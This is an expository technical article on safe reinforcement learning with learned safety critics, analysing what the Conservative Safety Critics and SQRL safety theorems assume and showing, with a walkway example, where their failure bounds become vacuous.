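# What Safety Guarantees for Exploration with Learned Safety Critics Assume

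## Safety critics and the kinds of bound proved about them

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Some errors can cause damage, such as a walking robot falling and breaking a leg. A safety critic is a learned function that predicts how likely an action is to lead to such a failure, so that the agent can reject the action before taking it. It builds on the idea of a second value function, separate from reward, that tracks the chance of entering an error state. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) developed this idea in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* and applied it to a feed tank upstream of a distillation column.

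Several later papers prove that failures stay bounded while the agent is still learning. Their theorems depend on assumptions about the critic, the data and the environment, and they do not all bound the same quantity.

### The setting

Researchers usually model the agent's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state (the position and speed of a robot's joints, say), takes an action, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, often a probabilistic one. An episode is one run, from a starting state until the task ends or the agent fails. Later events usually count for less, with their weight multiplied by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, for each step of delay. The failure indicator C(s) is 1 if s is a failure state and 0 otherwise.

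A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost and a limit. The agent must earn as much reward as it can using only policies whose expected total cost stays within the limit. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count this among the most popular of the seven formulations they compare. When the cost is the failure indicator and the first failure ends the episode, the total cost is 1 in an episode with a failure and 0 in an episode without one, so its expected value is the probability of failing. Geibel and Wysotzki prove this identity for the undiscounted case, γ = 1. The limit, written χ, is then the failure probability per episode that the designer tolerates.

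For example, an agent might have to cross a walkway of ten cells beside a drop. Each action takes it across one cell, and it earns more reward the sooner it reaches the far end. It can hurry across a cell, with a 0.4% chance of falling over the edge, or creep across, which is slower but never causes a fall. A fall counts as a failure and ends the episode.

An agent that hurries all the way gets across with probability 0.996¹⁰, about 0.961, so it falls with probability 3.9%. Adding the ten risks gives 4%, a slight overestimate, because an agent that falls in one cell never reaches the later ones. If the designer tolerates χ = 2%, hurrying all the way is too risky. Hurrying across any five cells and creeping across the rest is just acceptable, with a risk of 1.98%.

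### How the critic turns failures into warnings

The failure indicator stays at 0 until the agent has actually fallen, which is too late for a warning. The critic's job is to carry that signal back to the earlier actions that made the fall likely. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, and Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, both train their critics on the following relation, a version of what reinforcement learning calls a Bellman equation:

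Q_C(s, a) = C(s) + (1 − C(s)) · γ · E[Q_C(s′, a′)]

Here Q_C(s, a) is the predicted risk of taking action a in state s, s′ is the state that follows, a′ is the action the policy takes there, and E is the average over the randomness in that next step. The first term is the current risk. In a failure state, the prediction is 1 and the rest of the equation drops out. In any other state, the prediction is the discounted average risk of the next state and action. Thananjeyan and colleagues note that with γ = 1, the result is the probability of ever failing. With a smaller γ, distant failures count less than near ones.

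For a policy that always hurries along the walkway, with γ = 1, the critic's values can be calculated backwards from the tenth cell. Hurrying across that cell leads to a fall with probability 0.4% and otherwise to the far end, where the risk is zero, so the critic's value in the tenth cell is 0.4%. In the ninth cell, the value is 0.4% plus 99.6% of 0.4%, or about 0.8%. Repeating the calculation back to the first cell gives a value of 3.9% there.

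In practice, a critic is normally a neural network trained on recorded transitions rather than known probabilities. Each record contains the state, the action, the next state and whether a failure occurred. For each record, the training procedure computes the right-hand side of the equation using the critic's current estimate for the next state, then adjusts the network to shrink the squared gap between the two sides. Variants differ in what they predict and how cautiously. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) predicts only whether a four-legged robot will stay upright over the next stretch of steps, and combines several critics into one pessimistic estimate. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trains a single critic to overestimate the probability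 of failure.

### The veto, and what happens when nothing passes

The simplest use of a critic is to veto actions. The designer sets a veto threshold τ, and the agent executes the action its policy proposes only if the predicted risk is at most τ. Srinivasan and colleagues describe this as masking, which sets the probability of actions above the threshold to zero and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest.

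Sometimes every available action exceeds the threshold. This can easily happen on the walkway, for example with τ = 2% and the critic computed above, which assumes that the agent will hurry from the next cell onwards. At the first cell, hurrying scores 3.9%. Creeping is perfectly safe in itself, but it scores 3.5% because the critic assumes that the agent will hurry through the nine cells ahead. Both scores are above the threshold.

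In such a case, Srinivasan and colleagues let the agent take the action with the lowest predicted risk. In their experiments, these actions typically steadied the robot and kept it from earning much reward for the rest of the episode. Bharadhwaj and colleagues use a similar rule. The agent draws up to 100 candidate actions from its policy and, if all of them exceed the threshold, executes the least risky one. Under this rule, the agent on the walkway creeps across the first four cells because every action fails the test, creeps across the fifth because only creeping passes, and may hurry from the sixth on. Its true risk is 1.98%.

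That outcome depends on the agent being able to creep. If the least risky action in some state has a 30% chance of failure, the agent takes that chance, whatever τ is. The agent uses τ to screen candidate actions, but τ doesn't limit the risk the agent runs.

Other designs hand control to a second policy. In *Recovery RL*, a learned recovery policy, trained to lower the critic's value, supplies the action whenever the main policy's proposal fails the test. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) also uses a backup policy, but its test measures how much riskier an action is than what the backup policy would do in the same state, a difference known as the advantage. If the backup policy on the walkway is to creep, then wherever the agent stands, hurrying across one cell scores 0.4% and creeping scores zero, so creeping always passes.

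### Acting on a critic that is still learning

Most of this would be routine with an accurate critic, but during training the agent relies on a critic that is still learning, largely from the agent's own failures. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) points out that in earlier methods that learn a risk function step by step this way, the agent has to visit error states such as car collisions and helicopter crashes repeatedly before the estimate is accurate. Bharadhwaj and colleagues accept this limit for their own method, writing that zero failures is impossible with only a binary failure signal and no earlier data.

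Before the first fall, every recorded indicator is 0, so a critic that predicts zero risk everywhere fits the records perfectly. On the walkway, an agent that always hurries has a 67% chance of finishing its first ten walks without falling, and after them such a critic would allow any action. Even after failures occur, the critic's estimates for earlier states depend on its estimates for later ones, so errors spread backwards along with information about the failures. Vetoes also limit the data, because if the critic wrongly rejects an action, the agent stops taking it and never collects the records that would correct the mistake.

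Experiments show that failures do occur in this early phase. Bharadhwaj and colleagues set the tolerated failure probability to zero in some simulated robot tasks and still saw quite a few failures, which they attributed to the critic's inaccuracy in the initial stages. Average failures per episode dropped below the specified thresholds after about 500 episodes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) reports results for both a critic trained beforehand and one learned during the task, on a simulated map where the agent has to keep out of a military zone and away from a school during school hours. The agent committed almost no violations with the pretrained critic. With the critic learned during the task, it still committed some, though 87% and 83% fewer than two baseline methods.

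When the critic is trained beforehand, the failures it learns from happen outside the real task. Srinivasan and colleagues let the agent fail in a practice environment where failures are tolerable, and Thananjeyan and colleagues start from recorded examples of violations, which people can collect under supervision. The critic then starts the real task with some knowledge, and a proof must assume that this knowledge carries over. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can certify any policy as safe without structural assumptions about the unknown environment.

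### What a guarantee can bound

"Safety during training" means quite different things in different papers in this field. The table applies four possible meanings to the agent that always hurries.

| Quantity that a guarantee may limit | Value for the hurrying agent |
|---|---|
| Failure probability of each policy, per episode | 3.9% |
| Expected number of failures per episode | 0.039 |
| Expected total failures over 100 episodes | 3.9 |
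| Probability that all steps of 100 episodes are free of failure | 1.8% |

The first two rows agree only because a fall ends the episode. If a fallen agent could climb back up and continue from the next cell, the expected number of falls would be 0.040, while the probability of at least one fall would remain 0.039. The expected number of failures is never smaller than the probability of at least one, so a limit on the expected number implies the same limit on the probability, as Wachi and colleagues show. The converse is not true, because an agent that fails in few episodes but many times in each of them can satisfy the limit on the probability and break the limit on the expected number.

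The gap widens when the cost is not a count of failures. In a race-car experiment by Vignola and colleagues, the cost is the kinetic energy the car loses in collisions. They prove that the expected total cost of every policy stays under a limit, but state that this does not cap the cost of any single run. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) also bounds expected cost throughout training, with a margin that depends on the accuracy of a learned cost critic.

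Averaging over steps weakens a guarantee further. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces the requirement that a whole run be safe with a requirement on the average safety of its steps, because standard algorithms can optimise the average. It states that meeting this requirement is necessary for safety but not sufficient. In the walkway example, 3.9% of the hurrying agent's walks end in a fall, yet the agent is still on the walkway at 98% of checks on average, with checks at the start and after each of the ten moves and a fallen agent counted as fallen from then on. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chooses costs so that a limit on cumulative cost does imply a limit on the failure probability of the whole run, up to an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1. The cost limit is stricter than necessary, since some policies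 that satisfy the probability limit violate it.

The best-known theorem of Bharadhwaj and colleagues bounds the failure probability of the policy produced by each update, but not the total number of failures during training. A designer who tolerates a 4% failure probability per episode would accept the hurrying agent under this type of bound, yet that agent has a 98% chance of falling at least once in 100 episodes. If training continues at the same risk, the expected number of falls grows in proportion to the number of episodes. For the total to grow more slowly, the risk per episode has to decline. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove a bound on total failures, on the condition that the tolerated failure probability shrinks as training proceeds. Total failures then grow at most with the square root of the number of recorded steps, so four times as much training at most doubles the bound.

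The strictest guarantees require the cost to stay under its threshold at every step with probability 1. Wachi and colleagues describe formulations of this kind aimed at uses such as planetary exploration and medical treatment. On the walkway, only an agent that always creeps would meet this requirement. A weaker version requires all steps to be safe together with high probability, which differs from requiring each step to be safe with that probability. The hurrying agent is safe at each step with probability 99.6%, but its probability of getting through even a single walk with every step safe is 96.1%.

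Each of these bounds can apply during training or only to the finished policy. Many algorithms for constrained Markov decision processes have proofs only for the finished policy, and their agents may break the constraint freely during training. Wachi and colleagues tabulate which methods have a guarantee for which phase. They list none in either phase for *Recovery RL* or *Conservative Safety Critics*, although *Conservative Safety Critics* states its theorem for every policy update. Settling that disagreement requires checking what the theorem assumes.

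### What "with high probability" ranges over

Most of the theorems hold "with probability at least 1 − ω", or a similar expression, where ω is a small number. This ω is an upper bound on the chance that the guarantee itself does not hold, which is different from the chance of an accident.

Vignola and colleagues make this distinction explicit for their own result. Their limit on expected cost holds with a probability taken over the randomness of learning, which covers the data the agent collects and the candidate models of the environment the algorithm draws. The expected cost already averages over randomness within individual runs, such as badly timed noise. In the theorem of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, ω reflects the error in estimating a policy's failure rate from a limited sample of episodes.

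Suppose a theorem gives χ = 2% with ω = 5% on the walkway, and 1,000 agents each train from scratch. In at least about 950 of these training runs, the policy in use falls on at most 2% of its walks. In the remaining 50 or so, the theorem gives no bound, and the policy might fall every time. The theorem therefore guarantees only that a randomly chosen agent has at most a 6.9% chance of falling on a single walk, which is 2% of the 95% of runs where the bound holds plus all of the other 5%. Lowering χ alone will not bring that figure below 5%.

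It also matters whether the probability covers all of training at once. Under the guarantee of Vignola and colleagues, the limit holds for every episode simultaneously with probability at least 1 − 2δ, where the designer chooses δ. If a theorem instead offers 95% for each update separately, the chances of a broken guarantee can add up. Over 100 updates, the union bound on the probability of at least one breach is 100 × 5%, or 5, which is vacuous because no probability can exceed 1. To avoid a vacuous bound, the designer must make ω much smaller for each update, which takes more data.

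## The Conservative Safety Critics theorem, step by step

Bharadhwaj and colleagues bound the failure probability after every policy update for an agent that has the failure indicator but no model of the environment and no safe controller. In each training epoch, the agent runs a batch of episodes under the veto, stores every transition, and then uses the stored transitions to update the critic and the policy. The critic deliberately overstates risk, the veto threshold tightens when recent episodes have failed often, and a KL limit keeps each new policy close to the last.

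### Training the critic to overstate risk

The pessimism comes from a method for learning from a fixed set of records. A learner that can't try actions out tends to favour those whose value it has overestimated, because no record corrects the mistake. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, countered this with an extra training term. It lowers the estimated reward of actions that the learner's policy chooses more often than the records do. Bharadhwaj and colleagues flip the sign, so that the same term raises estimated risk. Their critic minimises

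α · (E_records[Q_C(s, a)] − E_policy[Q_C(s, a)]) + ½ · E_records[(Q_C(s, a) − target)²]

E_records averages over recorded states and the actions the agent took there. E_policy averages over the same states, with actions drawn from the current policy. The target is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation given earlier, so the squared part is ordinary critic training. The part in front pushes predicted risk up for the current policy's actions and down for the recorded ones, and the pessimism weight α sets how strongly.

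Suppose that in one cell of the walkway the recorded agent hurried on 10% of its visits, while the current policy hurries half the time. If the critic can represent any function, each estimate settles at its target plus α·(π/β − 1), where π is the action's probability under the current policy and β is its share of the records. With α = 0.05, the predicted risk of hurrying rises by 20 percentage points and that of creeping falls by 2.2. Averaged over the current policy's choices, predicted risk rises by 8.9 points.

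So the critic overestimates the policy's risk on average but underestimates the risk of creeping. This is consistent with Kumar and colleagues' results. For this form of the objective, they prove a guarantee for the average over the policy's actions in each recorded state, and they show that it doesn't extend to every action. (A harsher form, which omits the term for recorded actions, does cover each action.) The guarantee also needs an α large enough to outweigh sampling error, and the pessimism vanishes wherever the policy matches the records. The veto is applied to one action at a time, so it may allow a common action whose risk the critic has underestimated.

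### The veto threshold and the policy update

The agent sets its veto threshold from its recent record:

τ = (1 − γ) · (χ − F)

F is the average number of failures per episode in the previous epoch, so χ − F is the unused part of the tolerated failure probability. Multiplying by 1 − γ spreads this remainder over the effective length of the discounted future, which is 1/(1 − γ) steps. With γ = 0.99, that is 100 steps, so each action gets a hundredth of the remainder.

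The policy update then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward advantage, subject to two constraints. The average KL divergence from the old policy, over the states that the old policy visits, must be at most d_KL. And the predicted failure rate of the new policy must stay within the tolerance:

F + E[Â_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ χ

Here Â_C is the critic's estimate of the advantage relative to the old policy. The average is over the old policy's states and the new policy's actions. In practice the algorithm solves this problem only approximately, by taking gradient steps on reward minus λ times the constraint violation, where the multiplier λ sets how heavily risk is penalized.

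### Lemma 1 and Theorem 1

Lemma 1 is meant to show that the constraint holds. Its proof starts from the veto. If every executed action passes, then Q_C(s, a) ≤ τ for all of them. The advantage is Q_C minus an average risk, which can't be negative, so Â_C(s, a) ≤ τ as well. Inserting the definition of τ and rearranging gives F + Â_C(s, a)/(1 − γ) ≤ χ for each action, and the same inequality then holds for the average. Theorem 1 converts this statement about measured and predicted quantities into one about the true failure probability of the new policy. With probability at least 1 − ω,

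V_C(π_new) ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2·d_KL) · γ · ε_C / (1 − γ)²

Apart from χ, γ and d_KL, which the designer chooses, the terms are:

- ζ, the sampling error, is the gap between the old policy's true failure rate and the measured rate F. It shrinks as the agent collects more samples.
- Δ is the average amount by which the critic overstates the advantage of the new policy's actions. It enters with a minus sign because the update keeps the overstated risk within χ, which leaves the true risk lower.
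- ε_C is the size of the new policy's average risk advantage in the state where that size is greatest. It measures how much riskier or safer the new policy's choices can be than the old policy's in any one state.

In the theorem's statement, ζ shrinks in proportion to 1/N for N samples, but the proof of Theorem 3 uses the more usual 1/√N. With 1/√N scaling, an estimate of a true 3% failure rate from 100 episodes has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, more than half the failure rate.

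### Where the policy-change term comes from

The last term deals with a gap in the agent's experience. All its measurements come from states to which the old policy leads, and the new policy may lead elsewhere. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proved the bound that Bharadhwaj and colleagues use here. It builds on an exact identity for the change in discounted cost between an old policy π and a new policy π′:

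V_C(π′) − V_C(π) = E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ), with states and actions both drawn from π′

The agent can't evaluate the right-hand side because it hasn't yet visited the new policy's states. Instead, it uses the old policy's states with the new policy's actions. The average advantage in any state is at most ε_C in absolute value. The substitution therefore causes an error of at most ε_C/(1 − γ) times the distance between the two state distributions, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in probability.

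Achiam and colleagues then bound that distance by 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average total variation between the policies. Total variation is half the summed difference in action probabilities, or roughly the share of decisions on which the policies part ways. A single different decision can put the agent on another path for the rest of the run, which is why the effective length 1/(1 − γ) appears a second time. Finally, Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits total variation to the square root of half the KL divergence. A KL limit of d_KL thus caps the average total variation at √(d_KL/2). Multiplying the pieces gives

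ε_C/(1 − γ) · 2γ/(1 − γ) · √(d_KL/2) = √(2·d_KL) · γ · ε_C / (1 − γ)²

This derivation holds only for discounted costs. Bharadhwaj and colleagues define V_C as the plain probability of failing in an episode and then apply the discounted bound to it. In their 500-step episodes, a policy that always fails at the last step has a discounted failure probability of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, about 0.7%, which would satisfy a tolerance of 3%. Setting γ = 1 would remove the mismatch but would also make the last term infinite.

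### The bound at the paper's own settings

The experiments use γ = 0.99 and d_KL = 0.01. Since nobody can compute ε_C before the update, Bharadhwaj and colleagues bound it by 2. The policy-change term is then

√0.02 · 0.99 · 2 / 0.01² ≈ 2,800

A limit of 2,800 on a probability is vacuous. To bring the bound back down to χ, the pessimism has to cancel this term, so Δ/(1 − γ) must exceed 2,800 and Δ must exceed 28. The proof includes this condition, along with the fact that the critic's output never exceeds 1. Because risks lie between 0 and 1, the true and estimated advantages both lie between −1 and 1, so Δ is at most 2. Even with Δ at 2, the bound would still be about 2,600.

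The value 2 for ε_C is looser than necessary, because two failure probabilities never differ by more than 1. With ε_C = 1, the term falls to 1,400 and the required Δ falls to 14, which is still seven times the maximum.

A stricter KL limit looks like the obvious remedy. Taking the maximum of 2 for Δ at face value and keeping ε_C at 2, the condition can hold once d_KL falls below about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a two-hundredth of the value in the experiments. But a limit that strict also shrinks Δ. Writing out the advantages gives

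Δ = E[Σ_a (π_new(a|s) − π_old(a|s)) · (estimated risk − true risk)]

The critic's errors affect Δ only where the two policies give an action different probabilities, so if the policies barely differ, Δ must be small however wrong the critic is. By Pinsker's inequality, Δ is at most √(2·d_KL), which is 0.14 at the experiments' setting. With γ = 0.99 and ε_C = 2, the condition requires Δ to be more than 198 times that bound. At the stricter KL limit, for example, Δ is at most 0.01, but the condition requires nearly 2. Lowering d_KL shrinks the bound and the required Δ in proportion, so no KL limit satisfies the condition. It could be met only with a discount factor below one third, at which an agent looks about a step and a half ahead.

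The proof also turns the condition into a minimum for the pessimism weight α, and this minimum grows as successive policies become more alike. For a typical update of the largest allowed size, the minimum is roughly 1,400, even without sampling error. Bharadhwaj and colleagues used 0.5 and found nearly the same performance with 0.05 and 5.

Other work has the same problem with this type of bound. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 and the same KL limit in their experiments, which makes their term about 5,600 times ε_C, while their cost limits were between 0.1 and 10. They write that an update with the full guarantee would take steps too small to be practical, and they present their algorithm as an approximation to that update. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that for language-model training with sequences of 4,096 steps, the classical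 bound allows an error of about 1,677, and calls the bound vacuous. That bound grows with the square of the sequence length, just as the term here grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ).

These figures also help settle the disagreement with the survey by Wachi and colleagues. The inequality exists, but at the published settings it is consistent with any failure rate.

### Overestimates that cancel

A pessimistic critic doesn't necessarily produce a positive Δ. Suppose the critic adds 20 percentage points to every action's risk in the tenth cell of the walkway, so that hurrying scores 20.4% instead of 0.4% and creeping scores 20% instead of zero. The old policy always creeps there, and the new one hurries half the time. The new policy's average score is 20.2% and the old one's is 20%, so the estimated advantage is 0.2 points, the same as the true advantage. The overestimate cancels because it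 is equal for both actions, so Δ is zero and the bound is no tighter than with an accurate critic.

Such an error does affect the veto, which compares Q_C itself with τ and would now reject every action. The proof of Lemma 1 loses this extra strictness when it replaces Q_C with the advantage.

For Δ to be positive, the critic must overstate risk more for actions that are more likely under the new policy than for other actions. The training objective does encourage this, because its α term is the difference between the critic's estimates for the policy's actions and for the recorded ones, and adding a constant to every estimate doesn't change that difference. Bharadhwaj and colleagues cite a result from Kumar and colleagues for their claim that Δ is positive. The result doesn't establish the claim, because it concerns the average risk under a single policy and the theorem depends on the difference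 between two. The critic may overstate the risk of both policies but overstate the old one's by more, which makes Δ negative.

Uniform inflation can still arise through the Bellman target, because a pessimistic estimate for one state raises the estimates of all actions that lead there. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this. It tested agents with ordinary critics, conservative critics, and a new version that is more pessimistic where the critic is uncertain. On a car-navigation task, it compared each critic's map of predicted costs with the true one and attributed "uniform cost inflation" to the conservative critic. That critic's map separated safe from unsafe areas better than the ordinary critic's did, but the error in its slopes, which the policy learns from, was more than three times as large (1.95 against 0.58). Agents with the conservative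 critic had a lower mean cost than agents with the ordinary one on only two of six tasks. Results varied widely between runs, so they are weak evidence about any single task, but they don't suggest that more pessimism reliably means fewer violations.

Achiam and colleagues instead added their safety margin to the cost itself. They raised it by a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon, then kept the total within the limit. A uniform overestimate of that probability tightens their constraint because it raises the measured cost. In *Conservative Safety Critics*, a uniform overestimate by the critic has no such effect, because the level of cost comes from counted failures and the critic supplies only differences.

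### Whether every executed action passes the veto

Lemma 1 assumes that every executed action satisfies Q_C(s, a) ≤ τ. With χ = 0.03 and γ = 0.99, τ is at most 0.0003, and it reaches that value only after an epoch with no failures. At that value, an action passes if the critic estimates the chance of failure over the whole discounted future at 0.03% or less, which is a hundredth of the 3% the designer tolerates for the episode.

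If that premise held for an accurate critic, the rest of the proof would be unnecessary. The risk of the first action in an episode already includes the chance of failing later. If that risk is at most 0.03%, the (discounted) probability that the episode fails is also at most 0.03%, and no policy-change term is needed.

In practice the premise often can't hold. The algorithm starts by setting F equal to χ, so τ is zero throughout the first epoch and only an action with a predicted risk of exactly zero can pass. If 5% of episodes in an epoch end in failure, the next threshold is 0.01 × (0.03 − 0.05) = −0.0002. No probability is below zero, so the veto rejects every action, and the agent takes the least risky of those it has drawn. The premise of the lemma therefore fails after every epoch in which the failure rate exceeded the tolerance, which is when a guarantee would matter most.

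The threshold τ may have no effect in the implementation, depending on which of two descriptions in the paper the code follows. In one, the agent draws 100 candidate actions and picks the one with the lowest predicted risk among those that pass the threshold, or the lowest overall if none pass. Either way, it picks the action with the lowest predicted risk of the 100, so changing τ would never change its behaviour. In the other, the agent executes the first action that passes, so its choice can depend on τ.

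Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They cap the number of draws at 100 because a critic that greatly overestimates risk would otherwise reject everything and halt the agent. As a result, they write, the guarantee doesn't hold early in training, while the critic is still inaccurate. They add that it held for most of the training in their experiments.

### Which policy the theorem bounds

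The agent in effect has two policies. The unfiltered policy is the neural network that proposes actions, and the filtered policy is how the agent acts after the veto and the fallback select from those proposals. Theorem 1 bounds the failure probability of the unfiltered policy π_new, the solution of the update problem, but the failures during training come from the filtered policy.

The proof mixes the filtered policy with the unfiltered network. The inequality Q_C ≤ τ applies to filtered actions, but Lemma 1 then averages over the new network's unfiltered actions. Similarly, the agent measures the rate F with the veto on, but the proof treats it as an estimate for the network alone.

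In the walkway example, filtering the network's proposals can greatly change how often the agent falls. Suppose the network proposes hurrying 95% of the time in every cell. Without filtering, the agent falls on 3.7% of its walks. If it instead draws 100 candidates in each cell and the critic correctly ranks creeping as safer, at least one candidate is nearly always to creep, and the agent falls on about 0.02% of its walks. F is then about 0.02%, so ζ is about 3.7 percentage points. Collecting more episodes won't reduce ζ, because it isn't a sampling error here.

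The first of two ways to make the argument consistent is to read the theorem as a statement about the unfiltered network and leave the veto out of the proof. The update problem already contains the inequality that Lemma 1 is meant to establish, so an exact solution satisfies it. This reading requires an optimiser that solves the problem exactly, but the algorithm takes approximate gradient steps. It also requires F to come from episodes without the veto, which would expose the agent to the risks that the veto removes.

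The other option is to apply the theorem to the filtered policy, but then the KL limit would have to apply to filtered policies too, and the algorithm doesn't enforce that. When τ moves from slightly positive to slightly negative between epochs, the actions that pass the filter can change completely while the network hardly changes.

If the critic were exact, a bound on the network's failure rate would also hold for the filtered agent, because discarding the riskier proposals can't raise the failure rate. That step needs a separate proof when the critic is learned, and the paper doesn't give one.

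### Total failures and the cost in reward

Theorem 3 bounds the total number of failures, which requires the tolerance χ_t to shrink over time. Bharadhwaj and colleagues make χ_t proportional to 1/√t in episode t. The sum 1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√k is less than 2√k, so the total number of tolerated failures grows only with the square root of the number of episodes.

For example, let χ_t = 0.3/√t. The tolerance is then 3% in episode 100 and 0.3% in episode 10,000. The tolerated failures add up to about 6 over the first 100 episodes and about 60 over the first 10,000, whereas a constant 3% tolerance would allow 3 and 300. Failures become rarer, but the tolerated total still grows without limit, which matters when a single failure can destroy the robot.

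The sampling errors add up in a similar way. The full bound is proportional to √(|S|·|A|·T), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and T is the number of recorded steps. This works for a small grid, but the robots in the experiments have continuous positions and joint angles, so |S| is infinite and the bound is vacuous.

The proof also sums the pessimism and policy-change terms over all episodes and then drops the sum. Dropping it is valid only if the pessimism is at least as large as the policy-change term, which again requires Δ > 28, this time over the whole of training. If this condition fails, each episode can increase the bound by up to about 2,800, and the total grows in proportion to the number of episodes. An episode contains at most one failure, so the number of episodes is then a better bound.

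Theorem 2 bounds the gap to the best achievable reward. The bound has one term that shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T now counts policy updates, and an extra term for the safety constraint. The extra term is K/(ηT) times the sum of the multipliers λ used so far, where η is the learning rate and K is at most (1 − χ) + 4√(2·d_KL)·γ/(1 − γ)². At the paper's settings, K is about 5,600, and changing χ from 0 to 5% moves it by only 0.05. Stricter tolerances did slow learning in the experiments, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues present this as consistent with their theory, but the formula predicts almost no effect from χ itself.

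The proof also assumes that λ only decreases. In the standard version of this method, as Achiam and colleagues write it, λ rises whenever the measured cost exceeds the limit.

### The experiments and the authors' own caveats

The experiments cover five simulated domains. In two of them, a point-like agent and a car must navigate around traps, and each fails after spending 25 steps inside the traps. In two others, a robot arm must push a block across a table, either without toppling it or without letting it leave a marked area. In the fifth, a four-legged robot must walk without falling. Episodes last 500 steps, and the results are averages over four random seeds.

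Bharadhwaj and colleagues compared their method with an unconstrained algorithm, the same algorithm with a penalty of 10 for each failure, Achiam and colleagues' method, and an agent that uses an ensemble of 20 safety critics. Their agent failed up to 50% less often than earlier safe-exploration methods and earned similar or better rewards. Achiam and colleagues' method and the ensemble also eventually came close to zero failures, but took longer. In the car domain, adding 1,000 transitions hand-labeled as safe or unsafe before training reduced failures further.

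These are real improvements, though four seeds are few for estimating how often a rare event occurs. In the walking task, the policy also started from a controller that could already keep the robot standing, an advantage the theorem does not assume.

A bound of 2,800 is compatible with every possible failure rate, so the improvements don't confirm the theorem. Picking the least risky of 100 candidates, changing the policy slowly and training the critic pessimistically could each account for part of the result. The runs with χ = 0 most clearly separate the algorithm's behavior from the theorem. In those runs τ can never be positive, so the premise of Lemma 1 fails at essentially every step and the agent relies on the fallback throughout. Failures occur early in these runs and later decline, as expected from choosing the safest-looking candidate with a critic that gradually improves.

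In their discussion, Bharadhwaj and colleagues concede that their theory can't account precisely for the critic's early errors. They also expect that, without further assumptions, the method will fail on tasks that are hard to solve at all, for instance because the robot is difficult to stabilise. The abstract in the conference listing states that the constraints "are satisfied with high probability", but the abstract in the full paper states that they are "likely to be satisfied".

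### What the theorem still explains

The inequality supports the algorithm's design, even though its numbers guarantee nothing. It splits the new policy's risk into the old policy's risk and the change from it. The agent can measure the old policy's risk by counting failures, so the critic only has to predict the change. This is easier than predicting the whole risk, and errors that are equal across actions don't affect the prediction.

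The split also justifies small updates. When a policy changes slightly, evaluating it on the old policy's states is accurate to first order, as Achiam and colleagues note. The worst case behind the figure of 2,800 requires the new policy to drift towards the states where its choices are most dangerous, and ordinary updates come nowhere near that. In Achiam and colleagues' experiments, costs settled close to the chosen limits, although their bound would have allowed overshoots in the thousands. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still starts from the same limited policy change and the same estimate on the old policy's states.

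The formula also shows that the theorem would have some content if the KL limit applied in every state separately and were much smaller. The limit in *Conservative Safety Critics* applies to an average over states, so the policy may change completely in a rarely visited state, and ε_C has to allow for that. With a separate limit in every state, the new policy's average risk could differ from the old one's by at most √(d_KL/2) in any state. The policy-change term would then be at most d_KL·γ/(1 − γ)², which is 99 at the paper's settings. That is still vacuous, but it now falls in direct proportion to d_KL. With d_KL at one millionth, each update could add at most about one percentage point to the failure probability, without relying on pessimism. Learning would be slower, since a KL limit 10,000 times smaller means policy steps about 100 times shorter, and the agent would have to keep measuring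 its failure rate along the way.

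## Assuming an exact critic, and whose behaviour it predicts

The theorem in *Conservative Safety Critics* uses the critic only to predict changes in risk, whereas Safety Q-functions for RL (SQRL), the method of Srinivasan and colleagues, uses it to estimate the whole risk. SQRL's safety theorem assumes that the critic is exact, meaning that its estimate equals the true discounted probability of failure. That probability depends on what the agent does next, so a critic can only be exact for a particular policy.

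### Practice first, then the real task

SQRL has two phases. In pre-training, the agent practises an easier task in a setting where failures do little harm. It alternates between improving its policy and running a few episodes under the current veto, and trains the critic on those episodes. In fine-tuning, the agent starts from the pre-trained policy and learns a new task with the veto on. A penalty for high predicted risk trains the policy to propose fewer actions that the veto would reject. The published pseudocode for this phase has no step that updates the critic. The veto threshold τ is also the tolerated failure probability.

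Early in training the policy is close to random, so without a veto a cautious action is often followed by a reckless one. A critic trained on those episodes would count the resulting failure against the cautious action. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on episodes run under the veto, in which the later actions are cautious too.

### The four assumptions

The theorem rests on these assumptions:

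1. After pre-training, the critic is exact for every state and action the agent has experienced.
2. An action leads directly to a failure state either with a probability above τ or not at all.
3. The pre-training data cover the states and actions that the agent meets in the new task.
4. In every state that is not a failure, some action has a non-zero chance of leading to another such state.

Srinivasan and colleagues write that they make these assumptions for the analysis "but not in our experiments".

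### Lemma 1 and Theorem 1

Lemma 1 states that any policy that takes only actions with a score below τ has a discounted failure probability of at most τ. The proof takes one line if the critic is exact for the policy the agent follows. The risk in a state is then the average of the critic's scores over the actions the agent takes there, and an average of numbers below τ is below τ.

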